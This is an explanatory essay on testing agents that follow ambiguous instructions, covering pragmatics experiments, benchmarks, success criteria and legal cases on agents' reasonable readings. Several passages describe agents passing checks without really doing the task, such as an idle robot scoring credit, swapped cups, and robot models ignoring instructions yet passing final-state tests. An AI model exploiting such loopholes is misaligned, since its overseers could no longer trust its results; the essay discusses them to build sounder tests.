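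The 206 people in the speaker group bet on which word someone would use for a particular object. The 263 in the listener group were told the word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group of 276 people were told that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and they also bet on the object. The third group's bets gave the starting probabilities, which Frank and Goodman could not calculate from the pictures.

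The speakers' bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions. The bets made without knowing the word barely correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19), but combining them with the model's word choices gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.99 with the listeners' bets. Some of this fit is easy to achieve, since nobody who hears "blue" should bet on a green object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

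These numbers don't show that listeners think about how speakers choose words. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared the model with a simpler one that used only the literal meanings and the starting probabilities. Across three experiments, the full model fitted listeners' answers well, but no better than the simple one. Speakers did choose informative words, but listeners rarely took that into account.

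With equal starting probabilities, the simple model interprets "blue" by giving each of the two blue blocks a probability of 0.5, while the full model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. This difference is small, and people may not show it. It may also depend on who is speaking. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares children and adults as speakers and finds that listeners' interpretations change with how well they think the speaker reasons. A tester who needs to know which block people would choose should show them the scene and ask.

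### Using what both people know

People do rely on shared knowledge. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes experiments in which Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) tested this on the Stanford campus. A student handed passers-by a photograph of four types of flower and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower stood out slightly, 55 per cent of people described it straight away. When none did, only 15 per cent described a flower. Everyone else asked which one the student meant.

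In the second experiment, the photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then the president, next to David Stockman, his budget director. Neither man stood out in the picture. When the student asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 per cent of people said Reagan and nobody said Stockman. When the question was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20 per cent said Stockman and nobody said Reagan. The rest asked for clarification. The first question suggested that the man was familiar and the second that he wasn't, which changed people's answers even though the picture and the words "this man" stayed the same.

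So the starting probabilities depend on what the speaker and listener both know and what the rest of the sentence presupposes, as well as on the picture.

Listeners also make mistakes with shared knowledge. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, sat a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of a grid of 16 slots, some of which were covered on the director's side. The participant could see three candles, but the smallest was in a covered slot, so the director could see only the other two. When the director asked for "the small candle", the director therefore meant the smaller of those two.

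The participants often considered the hidden candle anyway. An eye tracker showed that they looked at the hidden object more often, and for longer, when it fitted the words than when it was something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They reached for the hidden object in 23 per cent of the test trials, correcting themselves in 6 per cent and moving it in 17 per cent. In a second experiment, 40 participants put the hidden objects in place themselves, so they knew what the director couldn't see. They still reached for or grabbed a hidden object in 20 per cent of trials.

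Later researchers dispute what causes these errors. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* describes an argument that the task puts unusually heavy demands on selective attention. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, point to the prepared instructions, which a director working for the experimenters read out. When ordinary people directed instead, they gave more detail if they knew the listener might see objects that the speaker couldn't. In a replication of a 2003 version of the study, scripted directors gave less information than unscripted ones. Listeners seem to have expected the usual amount of detail and received less, and they made fewer errors as they learned what to expect from the speaker.

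Hawkins and colleagues also cite eye-tracking studies in which listeners took the other person's view into account from the earliest moments. But *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* notes that errors stayed common even when experimenters made the director's ignorance very obvious, such as by having participants hide the competing object in an opaque bag. The errors are real, but directors who spoke less helpfully than people normally do probably account for a good deal of the 20 to 23 per cent figure. The same caution applies to agents tested on instructions deliberately written to be ambiguous.

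A robot with an overhead camera is in the participant's position. It may see a third blue block that a box hides from the speaker. That block fits the words, so it belongs in the candidate set, but a speaker who doesn't know about it can't have meant it. This is the main reason to save the speaker's view along with the target.

### Learning how a particular speaker talks

The three blocks come from a simulation by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, which tests whether an artificial learner can discover a teacher's habits. The "naive" teacher picks at random from all the sentences that correctly describe the goal. When the goal is to put the red and striped blocks together, the sentence it picks is ambiguous three times out of four. The "pedagogical" teacher uses only sentences that fit no other goal.

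The learner infers the goal from how likely it would be to use the same sentence for each possible goal. At first it treats all correct sentences for a goal as equally likely. Eight sentences describe the red and striped pair, and seven describe the red and plain blue pair. Given "Put the blue block next to the red one", it compares 1/8 with 1/7 and gives the plain blue block a probability of 8/15, or about 53 per cent. The wrong block comes out slightly ahead because fewer sentences describe its pair.

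The learner then describes its inferred goal in its own sentence, and the teacher infers a goal from that sentence. If this goal differs from the original, the teacher starts again with a new instruction. A "literal" learner doesn't change how it uses language, while a "pragmatic" one lowers the probability of the sentence it just used for that goal by 0.1, then rescales the rest.

This check can miss an error. A learner that has wrongly settled on the plain blue block might say "Put red next to blue". That also fits the striped block, so the teacher may take it as confirmation.

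The naive teacher with the literal learner did worst. Using a pedagogical teacher or a pragmatic learner helped, and using both helped most. Literal learners kept misunderstanding at a steady rate, while pragmatic learners did so less often over time and eventually stopped when the teacher was pedagogical. The pragmatic learner also did nearly as well with teachers who favoured colour or texture as it did with the pedagogical one. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues present these results as curves, for a world with three goals and 14 sentences, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how much it would help with real speakers.

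### Inferring the target from what the speaker is doing

A listener who has watched someone work can often tell what they need next. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) contains 10,000 test episodes built around this idea. In each one, a simulated person starts a household task, such as slicing fruit and putting it in jars, then stops partway and asks a robot for help. The robot receives a text description of what the person has done and a request that may be as vague as "Bring me that."

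The program chooses the target before it writes the request. It first chooses a goal for the person and plans the steps. At a random point it stops the plan and chooses a useful subgoal, such as getting the knife from the sink. It is more likely to choose subgoals that save the person more work and take fewer words to specify. It then chooses the wording using a rational speech act model with ten rounds of speaker and listener reasoning, compared with one round in the block example.

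Wan and colleagues sort the episodes into four levels. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot, or a person playing the robot, did what was wanted. Under the partial view, the robot or person could see only the objects at their current location.

| Level | What a listener needs | People, partial view | People, full view | Trained model, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words alone | 76 | 92 | 25.5 |
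| 2 | The words and the speaker's goal | 52 | 80 | 10.4 |
| 3 | Also, reasoning about why the speaker chose those words | 20 | 36 | 3.9 |
| 4 | More information than the episode provides | 8 | 16 | 5.3 |

The human figures rest on only 25 episodes for each level and view, but the fall is too large to be chance. People used the speaker's goal well when they could see everything. They did poorly at level 3 because, according to the researchers, the program chose its wording as if the robot already knew the person's goal. A real listener has to infer that goal from a few actions, which sometimes don't contain enough information. So a tester can have a perfectly accurate record of the target even when nobody could have understood the request.

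When the researchers gave the trained model the subgoal in logical form, its success rate at level 3 rose only from 3.9 to 11.4 per cent. It still usually failed, so most of its failures can't have come from misjudging what the speaker meant.

Min, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Situated Instruction Following*, tested cases in which an instruction's meaning becomes clear only as the speaker moves. Their simulated robot first explores a house. Then some objects move while it isn't looking, and it receives an instruction with a hint, such as "Bring me a cup" and "I will be in the bathroom." If the house has two bathrooms, the destination is unclear, but the robot can follow the person to see which one they enter. The 240 validation tasks and 240 test tasks are divided equally among ordinary pick-and-place, tasks in which the object has moved, and tasks in which the person is moving.

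The better of two systems used GPT-4o as its planner. The main score combined success with the length of the robot's route. Given perfect vision and grasping, the system scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary tasks in unfamiliar test houses, 52 when the object had moved and 38 when the person was moving.

More surprisingly, in validation tasks with a moving person, the system succeeded in 75 per cent of the ambiguous tasks but only 15 per cent of the clear ones. It tended to follow the person even when there was only one place they could be going, and a clear task counted as a failure if the robot followed for more than 50 time steps. As with LLaVA-Video on Ambi3D, the high score on ambiguous cases means little without the score on clear ones.

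### Comparing models with people on the same task

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave people and language models the same set of puzzles, called the Instruction Inference task. A simulated person is trying to reach a gem in a grid of walls, keys and locked doors. The person takes some steps and then asks the agent for help, for example, "Can you go get the red key?" The agent has to work out which gem the person wants and fetch whatever they need to reach it, which may be more than they asked for. Of the 20 scenarios, 8 have clear instructions, 6 leave out something necessary and 6 have more than one interpretation.

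Fifty-two students each attempted ten scenarios and identified the person's goal 80.4 per cent of the time. After seeing seven worked examples with written reasoning, GPT-4o identified it in 85 per cent of scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 in 80 per cent. With a prompt close to the instructions given to the students, which included two walkthroughs, GPT-4o identified it in 50 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 60 per cent.

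Each of the 20 scenarios is worth five percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the students is less than one scenario. The models also had help that the students didn't, because the prompt with worked examples included a direct instruction to infer the desired gem from the person's movements. The results therefore don't establish that models match people, but they do show how much a prompt can change this kind of inference.

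The students' accuracy also varied widely, from 93 per cent on the easiest scenarios to 56 per cent on the hardest, in which the person asked for the red key. There were two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. The person was walking towards the blue key, which suggested that they would open that door themselves and wanted the agent to bring the other red key. A tester who reported an agent's failure on that scenario without giving the students' accuracy would make the agent look worse than it is.

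Requests are even less direct in *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark whose instructions never name the target. A simulated robot might be told "I need to rinse these ingredients" and have to find the sink. The 500 requests cover 64 kinds of object in 176 simulated scenes. Software chose each target and then wrote a request to match, so the "intended" object is the one the software had to describe, not one that a person had in mind. The researchers excluded requests that more than one object in the scene could satisfy.

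In a test of three vision-language models with the same navigation software, the models on average named the right kind of object in 48.3 per cent of episodes, came within two metres of the target in 68.7 per cent, and finished within two metres of it in 24.9 per cent. Some of the approaches must have been accidental, because the models got close to the target more often than they identified it.

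### How often people succeed when they try to be clear

The success rate in Tang and colleagues' study is a useful ceiling for human performance, because the speakers knew the target and were trying to describe it well. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time overall, 90.2 per cent when the software placed the balls at random and 84.9 per cent when it chose positions to cause misunderstandings. The study covered 1,485 scenes and 2,970 descriptions, and three listeners judged each description.

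These speakers were also better than average. To take part, they had to describe 15 practice scenes well enough that at least two of three listeners found the right ball in ten or more of them. About one attempt in eight still failed.

Ferret, the best model of 2024 at finding the ball from a person's description, was right 69.2 per cent of the time. People given GPT-4o's descriptions found the right ball 64.9 per cent of the time. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the human figure is still a reasonable standard for descriptions of this kind.

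It isn't a standard for "the blue block", because Tang's speakers could use as many words as they liked, and a listener who hears only "blue" has much less information. If speakers behaved as in Frank and Goodman's model, and each block were equally likely to be the target, no listener could be right more than 60 per cent of the time after hearing that word.

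## Choosing what counts as success

Even after recording the striped block as the target, a tester must decide whether moving the plain blue one counts as a failure, because some people who ask for "the blue block" would be happy with either. The tester needs a success criterion, a rule that turns the final state into a pass, a fail or a score. The rule can pass any object that fits the words, pass only the intended one, give partial credit for each requirement met, or let the instructor accept or reject the result.

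### Any object that fits

The most lenient test counts a run as a success if at least one candidate for "the blue block" ends up next to the red block. The plain blue block is a candidate, so moving it there counts as a success.

In *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), an agent follows instructions in a grid world of coloured doors, keys, balls and boxes. A small grammar generates every instruction, about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ of them, and defines what each one means, so a program can check the agent's actions without a human judge. If a description fits several objects, any of them counts. The agent can satisfy "go to a red door" by going to any red door, and "put a ball next to a purple door" has six acceptable outcomes in a world with three balls and two purple doors.

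This criterion rewards an agent for recognising the right kind of object and reaching it. It suits users who have no preference among matching objects, but training on it can teach the agent to favour some over others. The documentation for one BabyAI task, Farama Foundation's *Go To Obj*, gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. If a tester applied that formula to "go to a red door" and allowed 100 steps, reaching a door 10 steps away would earn 0.91 and reaching one 40 steps away would earn 0.64. The agent would therefore learn to go to the nearest red door, even when the speaker means one farther away.

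In longer tasks, the test for success may also need to check that the agent sticks with its choice. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 household tasks, each with its own checking program. Where several objects would do, the program lists them and accepts any one, or any two if the instruction mentions two. One instruction is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. Any two cups will do, but a further rule requires the same cups throughout. Without that rule, a robot could pass by filling two cups, leaving them in the kitchen and putting two others on the table.

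The block test has loopholes too. A robot that pushes both blue blocks up against the red one passes. So does a robot that does nothing, if a blue block was already there when the run began. Chang and colleagues found that their software had generated some tasks that were already complete at the start, such as moving a laptop to the living room and turning it on when it was already there and running. The tester can close both loopholes by comparing the final state with the starting state and requiring that exactly one blue block has moved.

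### What "a" and "the" tell the tester

If the speaker asks for "a blue block", it is usually right to accept any blue block the agent picks. "The blue block" implies that there is only one. When two blocks fit, the phrase doesn't show whether the speaker cares which one the agent picks, so a tester who accepts either is treating "the blue block" as if it meant "a blue block".

One *PARTNR* instruction is to "set the plants on the shelf" in a room with two shelves, and Chang and colleagues hold that the checking program must accept either one. But they count "Set the table for dinner" as a flawed task, because it doesn't specify which table to use or how many places to set, and nobody could settle those details without more communication or knowledge of the person's preferences. Both decisions seem right, but the two instructions have much the same grammar, so the decisions rest on a guess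 about what people care about.

Test designers also differ in how they use "a" and "the". BabyAI's grammar allows either article before any description, while ReaSCAN's commands use "the" only when a single object fits. A tester who borrows instructions from an existing benchmark should find out which convention it follows before drawing conclusions from the article.

### The book on the table

In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), the philosopher Keith Donnellan showed that even a definite description with a clear meaning can require different criteria for success on different occasions. He distinguishes two uses of phrases like "the book on the table". In the referential use, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to get the listener to pick it out. In the attributive use, the speaker means whatever fits the description.

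His example is the order "Bring me the book on the table". Suppose the speaker has a particular book in mind, but there is no book on the table and one is lying beside it. The listener could bring that book and ask whether it is "the book you meant". If it is, the speaker has the right book even though the description was wrong.

Now suppose someone has told the speaker that there is a book on a prized antique table, where nobody should put anything. If there is no book on that table, nobody can obey the order. Bringing the book beside the table would not count as obeying it, because the speaker never had a particular book in mind and only wants the table clear.

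The answer key for the referential order should store the identity of the book. A test that passes any candidate would fail the robot for bringing the book beside the table, even though the speaker wanted that book, because the candidate set is empty. The key for the attributive order should store the description and apply it to the scene when the robot acts. Suppose the speaker believes the book on the antique table is an atlas, and clicks on the atlas when the tester asks for the target. Someone then moves the atlas to a chair and puts a novel on the table. A key that stores the atlas would fail a robot that removed the novel, although the speaker wanted the novel removed.

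Recording which object the speaker expects isn't always enough because, as Donnellan points out, a speaker can believe a particular thing fits a description and still use the description attributively. He thought the difference between attributive and referential use lay in the speaker's intentions on that occasion, not in any ambiguity in the grammar or the words, though he said he had no argument for this. If he is right, analyzing the sentence alone won't reveal which use the speaker intended. A tester can ask the speaker one more question when saving the target: "If this book turns out not to be on the table, do you still want it?" The key needs to record the book's identity if the speaker says yes, and the description if the speaker says no.

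If there are two books on the antique table, the speaker presumably wants both removed. A robot that removes only one has acted on a candidate but hasn't solved the problem, so even with the attributive use, acting on any single candidate isn't always enough.

### Only the recorded object

When the speaker has a particular object in mind, the stricter test is that this object has moved to where the speaker wanted it and no other object has moved. The run in the running example fails this test, which requires the striped block to be next to the red one and the plain blue block to be where it started.

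This test rewards an agent for working out what the speaker meant, including from gestures, earlier requests and what the speaker can see. Of the four tests, it is the closest to what most users want. But it can fail an agent whose reading was sensible, whether or not the agent was at fault. It can also pass an agent by luck, since an agent with only the words to go on will still pick the striped block about half the time.

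A score far above half on such a task is a warning sign. If the striped block was the target in every training run, the agent may move it whatever the speaker says.

### Credit for each requirement

A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to a robot that drops a block and a robot that never moves. Partial credit distinguishes them by listing the requirements and scoring the share that the agent met. The two methods can produce very different scores. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks with an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8 per cent.

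For the blocks, a tester might list three requirements: the agent moved a block next to the red one, that block is blue, and that block is striped. Moving the plain blue block meets two of the three and scores 67 per cent. If the tester also requires that the block is upright, that the gripper has let go and that the red block has not moved, the same run meets five of six and scores 83 per cent. The score rises even though the agent still moved the wrong block, because the added requirements have nothing to do with choosing the object.

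Some of those requirements are also met before the agent does anything, so an idle robot gets credit for leaving the red block alone. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, avoids this by giving no credit for goals that were already satisfied at the start. A tester can do the same with the blocks by making "the red block must not move" a condition for passing that earns no credit by itself.

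The method of averaging also affects the score. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) averages the share of subgoals completed in each episode. *VABench* (2026) pools the subgoals from all tasks, so tasks with more subgoals count for more. Suppose an agent completes both subgoals of a short task and two of the eight in a long one. The first method gives 62.5 per cent and the second 40 per cent.

Partial credit is most useful for finding out where runs go wrong, which a single average would hide. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, reports 491 failed attempts. The agent met a subgoal in 89 of them, matched only the position in 230, and made no confirmed progress in 172.

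When the object matters, the simplest fix is to give no credit unless the agent acted on the intended object, and to score the other requirements only if it did. Moving the plain blue block would then score zero. The tester could instead report the choice of object separately, much as *VABench* lists acquiring the correct object as a subgoal and separates subgoals from final success.

### Reaching the right end by ignoring the instruction

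In the examples so far, the agent followed the words but missed the speaker's intention. An agent can also produce the final state the speaker meant without using the instruction, and it will then pass every test of the final state.

Robot-control models often act without relying on the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes training one with only camera images and no instructions. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of runs across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a version that received the instructions. The training and testing scenes were so alike that the image was usually enough to identify the task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still went for the salad dressing.

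One way to catch this is to change the target in the instruction but keep the scene the same. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", and made similar swaps in other tasks, success fell almost to zero. The models tended to carry out the original action.

Success rates can also miss an improvement in following instructions. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 390 failed runs by three general robot-control models, adding advice on what to do differently. The models succeeded in 12.8 per cent of runs with accurate advice and 11.8 per cent with the opposite advice, so the content of the advice hardly mattered. The researchers then trained models on descriptions of the robot's movements at each stage of a task. After this training, the robots moved in the direction the advice specified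 in about 84 per cent of episodes, up from about 53 per cent, but task success did not consistently rise.

Park and colleagues built a test in which the agent can't succeed without information that only the instruction contains, such as which part of an object to grasp or which way to go around a transparent barrier. None of the models they tested succeeded reliably.

### Measuring whether the agent took the route

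Researchers in robot navigation met the same problem in 2019. A common measure at the time, success weighted by path length (SPL), multiplies success (1 or 0) by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. SPL penalises a robot for taking a longer route even when the speaker told it to, so the researchers responded by scoring the whole route.

*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a robot that heads straight for the goal gets a perfect SPL of 1.0, while one that stays close to the described route gets 0.17. Under the paper's own measure, coverage weighted by length score (CLS), the first robot gets 0.23 and the second gets 0.87. CLS is the product of two scores: how closely the robot passed by each point of the reference route, on average, and how well the length of its path matches the length expected for that much coverage.

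They also trained one navigation agent to reach the goal and another to score well on CLS. The goal-trained agent had a CLS of 20.4 per cent whether it received the full instructions or only the last five words or symbols of each, so it was apparently not using the rest. The CLS-trained agent's score fell from 34.6 to 25.3 per cent when its instructions were shortened in the same way, so the earlier part had affected what it did.

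CLS doesn't depend on the order in which a robot visits places. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an errand: pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that goes to the bedroom first and the front door second covers the same ground and gets the same CLS, but it can't have delivered the newspaper.

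Their alternative, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), compares the two routes in order. It pairs the points of the reference route R with the points of the robot's route Q. The two starting points go together, as do the two end points, every point has at least one partner, and the pairing never runs backwards. DTW(R, Q) is the smallest total distance between partners that any such pairing can achieve. The score is

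nDTW(R, Q) = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of points in the reference route and d is how close to the goal the robot must stop to succeed. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the routes diverge.

For example, suppose a speaker tells a robot to go around three sides of an open square with 6-metre sides, and d is 3 metres. The reference route has four points, one at each corner. If the robot instead goes straight along the fourth side, its path has two points, the start and the end. Each of the two far corners is 6 metres from the nearest point on the robot's path, so DTW is 12 and nDTW is exp(−12/12), or about 0.37.

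| Route | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around three sides, as instructed | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight along the fourth side | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

In the newspaper errand, if the starting point, front door and bedroom are each 6 metres apart, the robot that visits them in the wrong order gets a CLS of 1 and an nDTW of about 0.37.

Ilharco and colleagues also asked nine people to rank simulated routes by which they would prefer a robot to take if it had been told to follow a given route. nDTW agreed with the rankings better than CLS did for 162 sets of routes and worse for 46. The raters saw lines on a grid and no instructions in words, so this shows that nDTW captures how similar two routes look to people. It can't show whether the reference route is the only fair reading of an instruction. If the speaker says "go past the table" and there are two tables, the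 reference route passes one of them, and nDTW penalises a robot for passing the other, just as a test that accepts only the recorded object would.

If the speaker cares only about the destination, the shortcut is better and nDTW is the wrong measure. Multiplying nDTW by success gives SDTW, a score for cases where both the route and the destination matter. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still lists both measures.

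### Asking the instructor afterwards

The remaining option is to show the instructor the result and ask whether they accept it, as the listener does with the book in Donnellan's example. This rewards results that people can use. It can also catch requirements that nobody thought to write down, and it doesn't fail a robot for bringing a different book that works just as well.

An instructor may accept an object they did not mean. Someone who wanted the striped block beside the red one may see the plain one there and decide that it will do, because having the robot try again would take another minute. They may also have changed their mind since giving the instruction. Suppose an agent moves the wrong block in half its runs, and the instructor accepts every correct run and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is then 80 per cent, although the agent moved the intended block only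 50 per cent of the time.

An instructor can also wrongly reject a run in which the agent did everything right. For example, they may have meant the striped block and received it, but then seen that the plain one would have looked better.

The wording of the question affects the answer. "I've moved the blue block. Is that all right?" invites a yes from someone who hasn't looked closely. It is better to point to the block and ask "Is this the one you meant?" and then "Do you want to keep it?" The tester can compare the first answer with the target recorded before the run. If the instructor says they meant the plain block but clicked on the striped one before the run, they have either changed their mind or misremembered, and the tester should score the run against the earlier record. The second answer shows how much a mistake mattered to the person.

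### The same run under each criterion

A tester doesn't have to choose one criterion before running the tests. If the log records which objects the agent moved and the starting and final positions, the tester can apply the first three criteria in the table to the same runs later. Acceptance is harder to determine afterward, because the tester has to ask the speaker while they still remember what they wanted. The table shows the result under each criterion when the agent puts the plain blue block next to the red one but the speaker meant the striped one.

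| Criterion | Result | What it is suited to evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| Any candidate will do | Pass | Basic skills, and requests where the user has no preference |
| Only the intended referent will do | Fail | Whether the agent works out what a particular speaker means |
| Credit for each requirement | 2 out of 3, or 0 if the wrong object cancels all credit | Where runs go wrong, and progress on long tasks |
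| The instructor accepts the result | Pass if the speaker settles for it, otherwise fail | Whether people are satisfied with a service |
| Fidelity to the route | No score, because the speaker didn't specify a route | Tasks where the speaker specifies how to get there |

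## Deciding whether a mistaken reading was reasonable

If the agent moves the plain blue block when the speaker meant the striped one, the run has failed because the intended block is not where the speaker wanted it. The agent is at fault only if it should have acted differently, given what it could see, hear and ask. In the three-block run, fault is arguable. The plain block is blue and nothing in the sentence favoured the striped one, but both blue blocks were in view and the speaker may have been there to ask.

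An agent can also be at fault even when it succeeds. If someone says "shred the blue folder" and there are two, an agent that picks at random may shred the right one, but it took a risk that a careful assistant would have avoided.

A tester should record both whether the agent did what was meant and whether its reading was reasonable, because different failures need different fixes. If the reading was unreasonable, the developer should change the agent. If it was reasonable, the problem was the instruction, and training the agent on that run may only teach it that "the blue block" means the striped one.

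Courts have long had to separate results from conduct when judging human agents, people who act on behalf of someone else. Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, set out the distinction for banks. If the contract fixes what a bank must do, failing to do it is a breach, however careful the bank was. If the contract leaves some freedom, the bank must act as a reasonably skilful and careful banker would. One of Leggatt's examples of the second case is an unclear instruction from a customer.

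Fraudsters tricked a bank customer into ordering transfers of £700,000, and she confirmed each one when the bank telephoned her. Her instructions were clear, and the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no general duty to second-guess her. By analogy, an agent told to choose "the striped block" has no excuse for choosing the plain one. If it is told to choose "the blue block", which could mean either, the tester has to judge how sensibly it dealt with the ambiguity.

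### An order with two meanings

The leading English case on unclear orders is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Joseph Livingston ordered 500 tons of sugar from George Ireland and his partners, who bought goods on commission. He set a maximum price to cover cost, freight and insurance, and said that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. They shipped 400 tons, and Livingston refused the sugar.

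Four hundred tons was too little if the order meant a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, but it was an acceptable instalment if the agents could buy and ship the sugar in parts. The House of Lords reversed the court below and decided for the agents. It held that when an order can fairly be read in two ways and the agent acts in good faith on one reading, the principal cannot reject the act by saying that he meant the other.

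Livingston's order was ambiguous about quantity and shipment, not about which object he wanted, so applying the rule to "the blue block" is an analogy. It is a fairly close one, because the rule depends on the order having two meanings, whatever they are about.

A mistaken reading is reasonable only if the wording of the instruction allows it. In Boden v French (1851), an agent had instructions to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. He sold at 15 shillings and sixpence on two months' credit, and the court accepted this as one fair reading. In Bertram v Godfray (1830), an agent had undertaken to sell stock when the price was "at 85 or over". The court held that "or over" did not let him wait for a higher price and that he had to sell at 85.

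### When the agent should have asked

An agent who notices that an instruction has two meanings can often find out which one the principal intended. In the Court of Appeal case *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff said that agents can ordinarily expect to act on their instructions without checking them first. But if an ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, he said, it may well be right to have the principal clarify it before acting, if time permits. He mentioned modern communications as a reason. A reply that might have taken weeks to reach an overseas merchant in the 1860s can often reach a robot in seconds.

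The dispute was about a shipment of cloves from Singapore to India. Punjab and Sind Bank had issued a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller. European Asian Bank paid the seller early, at a discount, and claimed the money back when it fell due. By then there were allegations of fraud, and the issuing bank refused to pay. European Asian Bank won because the issuing bank had told it unequivocally that it was entitled to act as it did and would be paid. It had also sent the issuing bank the documents to ask whether they were acceptable. The case therefore illustrates relying on an answer better than it illustrates failing to ask.

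Leggatt's statement of the current English rule includes Goff's limit. An agent who acts on an honest and reasonable understanding of an instruction has not broken the contract. But the agent must also have been reasonable in relying on that understanding, and sometimes won't have been if they could easily have checked it.

Leggatt also discusses Hilton v Westminster Bank (1926), which is closer to the problem of finding the right object. A customer sent a telegram telling his bank not to pay a cheque. He gave the correct payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque he had wanted to stop. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have suspected a mistake and asked. The House of Lords accepted that the bank had to take care, but found that it had done so. The two courts applied the same standard but disagreed about whether the bank had met it, so testers should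 expect some disagreement too.

An older decision was more lenient. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (Bertram, 1921), Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, had telegraphed his agent in India, Gordon Bonas: "You cable Alim renew." Weiss wanted the seller to renew an expired offer of coconut oil so that he could look for a buyer. Bonas thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and bought 150 tons. Bertram, the chief justice in Ceylon, said the telegram was not strictly ambiguous. But telegrams are curt and leave the reader to fill something in, and he thought Bonas had done so reasonably. This was one of several grounds for holding Weiss to the purchase.

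Bonas had not understood the telegram at first. He forwarded it to the seller and asked what it meant, but cabled Weiss only to report that he had accepted the oil. About a day later, Weiss refused to confirm the purchase. By Goff's standard Bonas looks careless, because he knew he was unsure and could have cabled Weiss to ask what he meant.

### What the agent knew

In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, makes an agent's authority depend on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Under section 2.02, which OpenCasebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, if the agent knows what the principal means by the words, a reasonable interpretation follows that meaning. Otherwise, it is the interpretation a reasonable person in the agent's position would reach, given the context, any circumstances the agent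 has notice of, and the agent's duty to act loyally for the principal.

Suppose the speaker has spent the morning calling the plain block "navy" and the striped one "blue", and the agent has a record of the conversation. If the speaker then asks the agent to move the blue block and it moves the plain one, the agent can't defend its choice by saying that navy is a kind of blue. "Blue" can include navy in general, but the agent could tell from the record that this speaker uses the words for different blocks.

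The Restatement applies the test at the time the agent decides how to act. If the speaker puts the plain block in a drawer before the robot moves, the robot should take that into account, even though the instruction came earlier.

The "reasonable person" standard doesn't depend on the abilities of the agent being judged. An agent can't excuse a mistake by showing that it is bad at noticing things, because then agents would be excused more often the less they noticed. If the camera image clearly shows the speaker pointing at the striped block, the tester should count the gesture as information the agent had, even if its vision model missed it.

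### Two ships called Peerless

Sometimes neither side has any reason to suspect a misunderstanding. The Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) concerned 125 bales of cotton due to arrive in England from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship. The buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October ship.

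The seller's barrister argued that the cotton could come on any ship called the Peerless, which amounts to accepting any candidate. The judges were sceptical. Chief Baron Pollock compared the contract to an order for wine from a particular estate when two estates have the same name. The buyers' barrister replied that the contract contained a "latent ambiguity", which appears only when someone learns there are two ships, and that the parties had therefore never agreed on the same thing. The judges stopped him and decided for the buyers without giving reasons, so that explanation is the barrister's, not the court's.

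The judges also assumed that the buyers' account was true. No jury examined whether the buyers had meant the October ship, and critics have pointed out that cotton prices had fallen sharply by the time the December ship arrived. A speaker unhappy with a result may likewise misreport what they meant, which is another reason to record the target before the run.

If the buyers' account was true, both readings fitted the words and neither party was necessarily careless. The case doesn't establish who should bear the consequences of an agent's mistake, since neither the buyers nor the seller were carrying out the other's orders. But agents can misunderstand instructions in the same way. A robot that can see only one blue block, because a box hides the other, is in the same position as the merchants who knew of only one Peerless, while a robot that can see both blocks is not.

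### Four questions about the run

These cases suggest four questions that a tester can ask about a mistaken action:

- Did the agent's reading fit the words, or a meaning that the agent knew the speaker gave them?
- Did the context favour that reading, or at least not count against it?
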